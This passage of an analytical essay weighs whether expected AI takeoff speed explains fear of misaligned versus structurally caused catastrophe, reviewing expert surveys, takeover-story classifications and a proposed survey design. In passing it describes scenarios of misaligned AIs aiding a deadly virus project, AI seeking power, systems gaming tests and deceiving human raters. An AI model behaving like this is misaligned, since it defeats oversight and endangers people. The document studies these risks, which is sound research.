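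In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky also argues that a competent engineer's first skill is knowing which projects to refuse. An aerospace engineer asked to build a contagious virus that made people immortal, using the methods that get probes to Mars, would say no because nobody understands ageing well enough to start. Yudkowsky thinks people understand AI even less, so a wise engineer would refuse to build superintelligence too. On his account, the heads of AI companies are the people who didn't refuse. If he is right about this selection effect, replacing one reckless executive would achieve little, because the industry would promote another.

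According to one defender, Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is extremely hard for the civilization now attempting it but not impossible, since more knowledgeable and more serious people could one day build superintelligence safely. The technical claim that alignment is hard and the institutional claim that society is not competent enough support each other, because the harder the problem is, the more competent a society has to be to solve it in time or to wait.

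This also explains how technical pessimists can make their case without assuming a fast takeoff. Even if people have enough time to learn, pessimists can argue that lessons from weak AI won't apply to strong AI or that institutions will waste the time. If two people learn that takeoff will take ten years instead of one, the one with less faith in institutions should therefore change their estimate of the danger less.

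Collier draws a different conclusion from the record so far. She couldn't think of many cases in which developers had failed to align an existing system because the problem was too hard. Either they fixed the fault, or it came from what the company wanted, as when chatbots flatter people to keep them using the product. Another participant named some fairly tricky cases, though none that were extremely hard. Collier described one of these, AI that games its tests, as a problem companies could solve but weren't prioritising. She said that if past performance were the guide, there would be a good case that people have little to fear technically but will "screw things up anyway" through power-seeking or laziness. Her view fits the common explanation well, because she expects continuity and so gives the record of present systems more weight than Yudkowsky does.

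### Disasters that need little intelligence

Kendiukhov, in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), goes further and argues that a civilization could be incompetent enough to lose to AI only slightly better than people. Kendiukhov complains that most takeover stories give the AI brilliant plans because they assume humanity's defenders are competent. Real developers make simpler mistakes. At OpenAI, a programming error once reversed the reward in a training run. Human raters had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and didn't find out until training had finished.

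In Kendiukhov's scenario, misaligned AIs and human sympathisers work on a deadly virus. The research is slow, takes many experiments and partly appears on public blogs. Some people are worried, but those with the power to act are busy or have been convinced that the danger is exaggerated. In other examples, a ministry orders a laboratory to turn off its safety measures to help industry, or a company leaves out an alignment method because it adds 2 percent to costs. None of this requires rapid self-improvement. The AIs have bad goals that people could recognise, and a competent society would catch them.

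One reader doubted that such AIs would kill everybody. Developing and running AI depends on chip factories, research laboratories and much else. A disaster caused by incompetent AIs might destroy enough of this to stop AI development while leaving many people alive. In the reader's example, AI fills the internet with scams and insecure code until people go back to paper. This is a serious objection to the claim about extinction, but it doesn't show that the disaster would be small or that people would use the pause in AI development well.

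Another reader thought that opinions about how competent the organisations involved are explain much of the disagreement over how hard alignment is. Optimists often say that some method could solve the problem. Pessimists may agree, but still expect those organisations to use it badly or not at all. Two people could therefore agree about takeoff and about whether a technical method could work, yet disagree about whether AI will kill them.

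Kendiukhov answered that the technical outlook was also bad. He said people would face fairly easy institutional problems before they reached the hard technical ones, and would fail to solve those too.

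## What do surveys and scenario classifications show?

The people discussed so far are mostly prominent writers, and their views can't show whether takeoff forecasts and beliefs about the source of catastrophe usually go together. A survey could show this if it covered both questions with the same people. Researchers have surveyed the field several times since 2020, but have mostly asked how likely a catastrophe is, or which catastrophe scenario is most plausible.

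### Which catastrophe do researchers expect?

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers at organisations that work on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. The survey told them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then gave a probability to each of five scenarios and to "other". The median was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five, and 20 percent for "other". A later breakdown of the results gives these averages:

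| Scenario | Average probability |
|---|---|
| One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| Many AI systems learn to seek influence, then fail catastrophically | 16% |
| AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want | 18% |
| A war made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse of AI | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the averages were similar. Each scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more, and 64 percent of respondents gave at least three of the scenarios 10 percent or less. But they didn't divide neatly into camps. If six equal camps had each been certain of a different scenario, the typical response would have been about 28 percentage points from the average. The actual figure was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the scenario. Most respondents spread their probability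 over several scenarios, and someone who gives 30 percent to misaligned goals and 25 percent to war is hard to classify as a technical or a structural pessimist. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their probability estimate for the scenario of a single, fast-rising superintelligence since they started working in the field. This seems to fit the common explanation, in which people stop expecting a fast takeoff and start worrying about something else. But Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned that respondents may have come to think that another catastrophe would happen first, without finding fast takeoff any less plausible.

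The published results can't settle this because they don't include respondents' views on takeoff. The wording of the superintelligence scenario also combines three beliefs: that there will be one leading system, that it will gain its abilities quickly, and that its goals will be hostile. A researcher who rejects any one of them has to give the scenario a low probability. A change in the average could therefore mean that people had changed their minds about speed, the number of actors, or alignment.

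Structural pessimists also had few options. War was the only scenario in which the behaviour of states was clearly the problem. None of the five scenarios described obedient AI systems whose owners compete until people lose control, as in later accounts of gradual disempowerment. Anyone who expected that had to choose "other", which also covered any other unlisted scenario. Some respondents described their "other" scenarios in comments, and at least a few were variations on the three scenarios about misaligned AI.

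The survey gives some evidence against the strongest version of the claim, in which fearing misaligned AI is the same as expecting a fast takeoff. On average, respondents gave a combined 34 percent to the two scenarios from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which is about a slow takeoff, and 16 percent to the fast-rising superintelligence. So about two-thirds of the probability they gave to misaligned AI went to scenarios that don't need a fast takeoff. This evidence is limited because the survey's descriptions of Christiano's scenarios didn't mention speed, so some respondents may have imagined them happening quickly.

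### Is too little research the problem?

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 answered. Both were about the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been. In the first, the cause was humanity not doing enough technical safety research, and in the second, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers were 20 percent for the first and 30 percent for the second, and the averages were about 30 and 40 percent.

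The difference between the two answers could be read as the part of the danger that comes from institutions, and several comments support this reading. One respondent gave 10 percent for too little research and 12 percent for disobedient systems, because people who build AGI might ignore the research's recommendations. Another gave 26 and 66 percent, because developers might apply a solution badly, or safe AI might always be less capable and competition would then lead to doom. A third gave 20 and 90 percent because they considered technical research necessary but far from sufficient.

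But other respondents took institutions into account in their answers about research. To explain what he meant by enough research, Bensinger asked people to imagine ten thousand top researchers working together for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone built AGI. One respondent pointed out that a civilization willing to wait for all that work must also be willing to give up some competitive advantage, and that this willingness would by itself remove most of the danger. Another thought that so much research might solve coordination failures, including the kind in Critch's Production Web, so they attributed some of those failures to too little research. Respondents who agreed about what would go wrong could therefore give different numbers.

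Unlike most surveys, Bensinger's separates what goes wrong from what would have prevented it, though neither of its two questions covers takeoff. The question about disobedient systems leaves out catastrophes in which every system does what its operator wants, and the question about research includes them only if more technical research would have prevented them.

The answers also depended heavily on where people worked. Respondents from MIRI put the danger from disobedient systems at 80 percent on average, while those from OpenAI put it at about 21 percent. MIRI staff made up about 19 percent of the people who named their employer in Bensinger's survey, but only about 2 percent in the earlier survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. That may be one reason the earlier survey's median estimate for existential catastrophe from AI of any kind, including misuse, was only 10 percent. Its respondents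 also chose from a list with fourteen options below 10 percent and two above 90 percent, which may have made low answers seem normal.

### What would change people's minds?

The most careful attempt to measure cruxes directly took place in April and May 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with each other. Neither side's forecasts moved far. By the end, the median worried participant gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12 percent.

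The participants looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change their estimates most. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full account of the project, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues scored each question by how far its answer would be expected to move someone's estimate. For example, a worried participant might start at 25 percent and see a 20 percent chance that an event will happen. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7 percent. The weighted average is still 25 percent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25), but either answer would change the estimate. A question is not a crux if either answer would leave the estimate near 25 percent, even if people argue about it a lot.

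The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects were not a strong crux for either group. This is slightly surprising if takeoff speed matters as much as people say, since Christiano defines it by how much AI changes the economy before it becomes extremely powerful. But the participants may have thought that nothing in the economy before 2030 would show how fast takeoff would be.

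The project's closest measure of takeoff was a question about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. Yet both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would exceed people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The typical sceptic therefore seems to expect centuries to pass between AI becoming able to do most intellectual work and AI becoming the main force that determines the future. That is a far longer takeoff than either Christiano or Yudkowsky considers likely.

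This suggests that takeoff speed helps explain who is worried about AI this century. Cotra's claim that one parameter underlies many disagreements was mostly about the same divide between people who are worried and people who aren't. The project could not show whether speed also explains which dangers worried people have in mind, because the organisers chose the groups by how much danger they saw. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that people within each group disagreed about which dangers were most likely, and it leaves the effect of those disagreements on their forecasts to future research.

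Some of Rosenberg and colleagues' findings bear on the split between technical and structural pessimists. They list four main sources of disagreement between the worried and skeptical participants: how long AI will take to far exceed human ability in every relevant field, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Beliefs about speed, alignment and institutions therefore all affected how much danger people saw. Six of the worried participants also lowered their risk estimates during the project, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. This suggests that at least some of the worried participants based their estimates partly on how they expected institutions to respond.

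### Surveys of the wider field

Larger surveys include many people who have never thought much about takeoff. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics and only about ten of them safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Based on their answers, respondents fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an agent that might become uncontrollable.

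None of the nine statements was about takeoff speed or coordination. Field based them on the most prominent objections in 42 interviews with AI researchers, so if those researchers had mostly been arguing about takeoff, one of the statements would probably have mentioned it. But the researchers were responding to the idea that AI might be dangerous at all, and pessimists who already accept this may disagree with each other about quite different questions.

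The clusters also give some indication of how common structural pessimism is. A structural pessimist could agree that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, but reject the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. In Field's sample, people who saw AI as a tool were more likely to think others were exaggerating the danger. Fear of obedient AI is therefore probably uncommon among AI experts in general. The sample included only ten safety researchers, too few to estimate how common this fear is among people who study AI risk.

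The AI Impacts surveys are much larger, covering thousands of researchers who had published at a leading machine learning conference. According to Field, roughly 40 percent of respondents to one of the surveys saw more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. That figure measures how many researchers are worried, and some of them may be worried about war or dictatorship.

A more recent expert panel, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, estimated how capable AI will be by 2030, which is different from how fast takeoff will be. In results published in 2025, the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks, and a 28 percent chance to slow progress, in which it is still only a useful assistant. If AI reached the "rapid" level through five years of steady improvement that transformed the economy along the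 way, that would be a slow takeoff.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, breaks down arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitions, factual claims, causal claims and moral claims. The same method would be useful for studying technical and structural pessimists, since Critch and Christiano disagree partly about what "aligned" means. But the paper compares "doomers" with "boomers", so it too deals with whether to worry rather than where catastrophe comes from.

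### Counting the stories

Classifications of catastrophe scenarios can show which combinations of takeoff speed and cause people have found plausible enough to describe in detail, but not how likely anyone thinks those combinations are.

In 2021, Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven well-known stories in which AI takes over. They called a story fast if it contained a sudden jump in ability, so their category combines speed with continuity. They also recorded whether one system or many took control:

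| | One system takes over | Many systems take over |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump in ability | 1 | 1 |
| No sudden jump | 1 | 4 |

The four slow stories with many systems are Christiano's three and Critch's Production Web. The one slow story with a single winner is Kokotajlo's, in which one project pulls ahead. Speed predicts the number of systems fairly well in this small collection, as the common explanation assumes, but every combination of speed and number of systems appears in at least one story.

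Clarke and Martin classified the AI systems' goals as undesirable in all seven stories, so five of the seven combine misaligned AI with a slow takeoff. This again counts against treating technical pessimism and fast takeoff as the same belief. But Clarke and Martin included only stories in which AI with undesirable goals ends up making the most important decisions, which excludes, for example, a war between obedient AI systems. Their classification therefore can't show whether structural pessimists tend to expect a slow takeoff.

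Clarke and Martin also considered how much each story depends on competition, and their analysis gives the common explanation some support. When a single system becomes superintelligent almost at once, competition may have made its developers careless, but the story works without it. In a slow takeoff, accidents are more likely to warn people of the danger, so the story needs a reason for them to carry on, which is usually that competitors would get ahead if they stopped. The worse the systems' goals are, the more visible the early accidents will be, and the stronger competition has to be to make people ignore them.

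A technical pessimist who comes to expect a slower takeoff may start talking more about competition without changing their mind about what causes catastrophe. They need competition to explain why nobody fixes the misaligned systems in time. Someone who compared fast-takeoff and slow-takeoff writers would find that mentioning races between companies correlates strongly with expecting a slow takeoff, and might wrongly conclude that the slow-takeoff writers were structural pessimists.

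In 2022, members of DeepMind's safety team classified stories of AI catastrophe by technical cause and by path to catastrophe, not by takeoff speed. The technical causes were "specification gaming", in which developers reward the wrong behaviour during training, and "goal misgeneralisation", in which the rewards are right but the system learns a goal that leads to bad behaviour in new situations. The paths were an AI system seeking power and complicated interactions between many systems that people depend on and can't easily stop. Five of the accounts they reviewed, by Carlsmith, Christiano, Cotra, Ngo and Shah, involved both technical causes and ended with AI seeking power.

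Carlsmith, Christiano, Cotra, Ngo and Shah don't all agree about takeoff, so agreeing on where catastrophe comes from doesn't seem to require agreeing on takeoff. But the team deliberately left out dangers that come mainly from people's poor decisions about how to use AI, and said it had done little analysis of interactions between many systems. Parts of its table on those interactions contain only question marks. In 2025 a larger group at Google DeepMind listed misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks as four kinds of danger, then concentrated on technical ways to prevent the first two. The shortage of structural accounts in such work probably has more to do with what technical teams choose to study than with how plausible structural catastrophes are.

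One reader of DeepMind's 2022 classification is a small counterexample to the usual pairing of takeoff speeds with catastrophe scenarios. The reader expected a much more abrupt takeoff than Christiano does, but found his story of AI systems that pursue what people can measure the most plausible way for things to go wrong. The reason had little to do with speed. The reader argued that training on human ratings already rewards deception, so Christiano's story needs fewer assumptions than one in which an AI deliberately plots to gain power. The reader added that if deceptive systems make more money, economic competition will favour them whether or not the systems intend to deceive.

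### What a modest correlation would mean

Suppose 100 researchers answered a survey that did ask about both takeoff speed and the source of catastrophe. Of the 50 who expect a fast takeoff, 35 are technical pessimists. Of the 50 who expect a slow takeoff, 25 are. The rest of both groups are structural pessimists. These numbers are invented, but a result like this would surprise few people in the field.

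The correlation between expecting a fast takeoff and being a technical pessimist is about 0.20 ((35 × 25 − 15 × 25) / √(50 × 50 × 60 × 40), or 500 divided by about 2,449). It would also be true to report that people who expect a fast takeoff are considerably more likely to be technical pessimists, since 70 percent of them are, compared with 50 percent of the others.

Suppose someone has to guess which kind of pessimist each of the 100 researchers is. Without knowing their takeoff forecasts, the best strategy is to guess "technical" every time, which is right for 60 of them. With the forecasts, "technical" is still the best guess for people who expect a fast takeoff, and it is right for 35 of them. For people who expect a slow takeoff, either guess is right for 25. The forecasts make the guesser more confident about some people and less confident about others, but the total number of correct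 guesses is still 60.

Small surveys would also have trouble detecting a correlation of this size. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey had 75 respondents, and in a sample of that size, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this large about 8 percent of the time. A survey would need roughly 200 respondents to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual significance level.

Even a correlation that is certainly real might have nothing to do with takeoff. The same 100 people could come from two communities with different opinions about nearly everything. The table shows how many in each group are technical pessimists:

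| | Expect fast takeoff | Expect slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Community A | 27 of 30 | 9 of 10 |
| Community B | 8 of 20 | 16 of 40 |
| Everyone | 35 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

If 90 percent of community A and 40 percent of community B are technical pessimists, whichever takeoff they expect, then expected takeoff speed and technical pessimism are uncorrelated within each community. The two would still be correlated in the combined figures if a larger share of community A expected a fast takeoff. Differences between communities could realistically produce such a correlation, given how much MIRI's answers differed from OpenAI's in Bensinger's survey. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that one of the most informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

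### How to test the claim properly

A better survey would measure takeoff without mentioning danger. It could ask how many years will pass between AI that doubles the pace of AI research and AI that outperforms the best human teams at every intellectual task. It should ask separately when the first will arrive, whether there will be large jumps along the way, and how many projects will have comparable systems at the end. Researchers could then check whether speed predicts anything better than continuity or the number of projects does. The survey would have to explain its terms, because a third of the experts in Field's sample had either never heard of the alignment problem or only heard of it.

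To find out where people think catastrophe comes from, the survey should avoid whole stories, which inevitably combine several beliefs. It could instead ask people to suppose that AI has caused a catastrophe, and to say how likely it is that the catastrophe would still have happened after each of two changes. In one, every AI system had been trying to do what its operator wanted. In the other, the developers had faced no competition but had still built the same technology. Without the condition that they still build it, nearly every catastrophe would count as a failure of coordination. The answers would sort people roughly like this:

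| Would it still happen if AI were aligned? | Would it still happen without competition? | Main source of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Probably not | Probably | Misaligned goals |
| Probably | Probably not | Competition |
| Probably not | Probably not | Both together |
| Probably | Probably | Something else, such as misuse |

Shah thought that fixing either misalignment or poor coordination would make Critch's and Christiano's stories implausible, so he would belong in the third row. The existing surveys have no way to record that view.

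Finding out whether beliefs about takeoff speed cause beliefs about where catastrophe comes from requires an experiment. Respondents could be randomly assigned to answer the questions about catastrophe assuming that takeoff will last either three weeks or ten years. In the invented example, 70 percent of people who expect a fast takeoff are technical pessimists. If their forecast is the reason, the share should fall to about 50 percent among those told to assume ten years. If it stays at 70 percent, something else is responsible, such as their view of how hard alignment is or how little they trust institutions. The survey should also ask about both.

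People are not always good at predicting how they would think if they believed something else, so the researchers should also ask the same people the same questions every year or two. As AI improves, some respondents will substantially revise their takeoff forecasts. The researchers could ask what changed their minds, and compare their new answers about catastrophe with those of colleagues who learned the same things about AI but kept their old forecasts.
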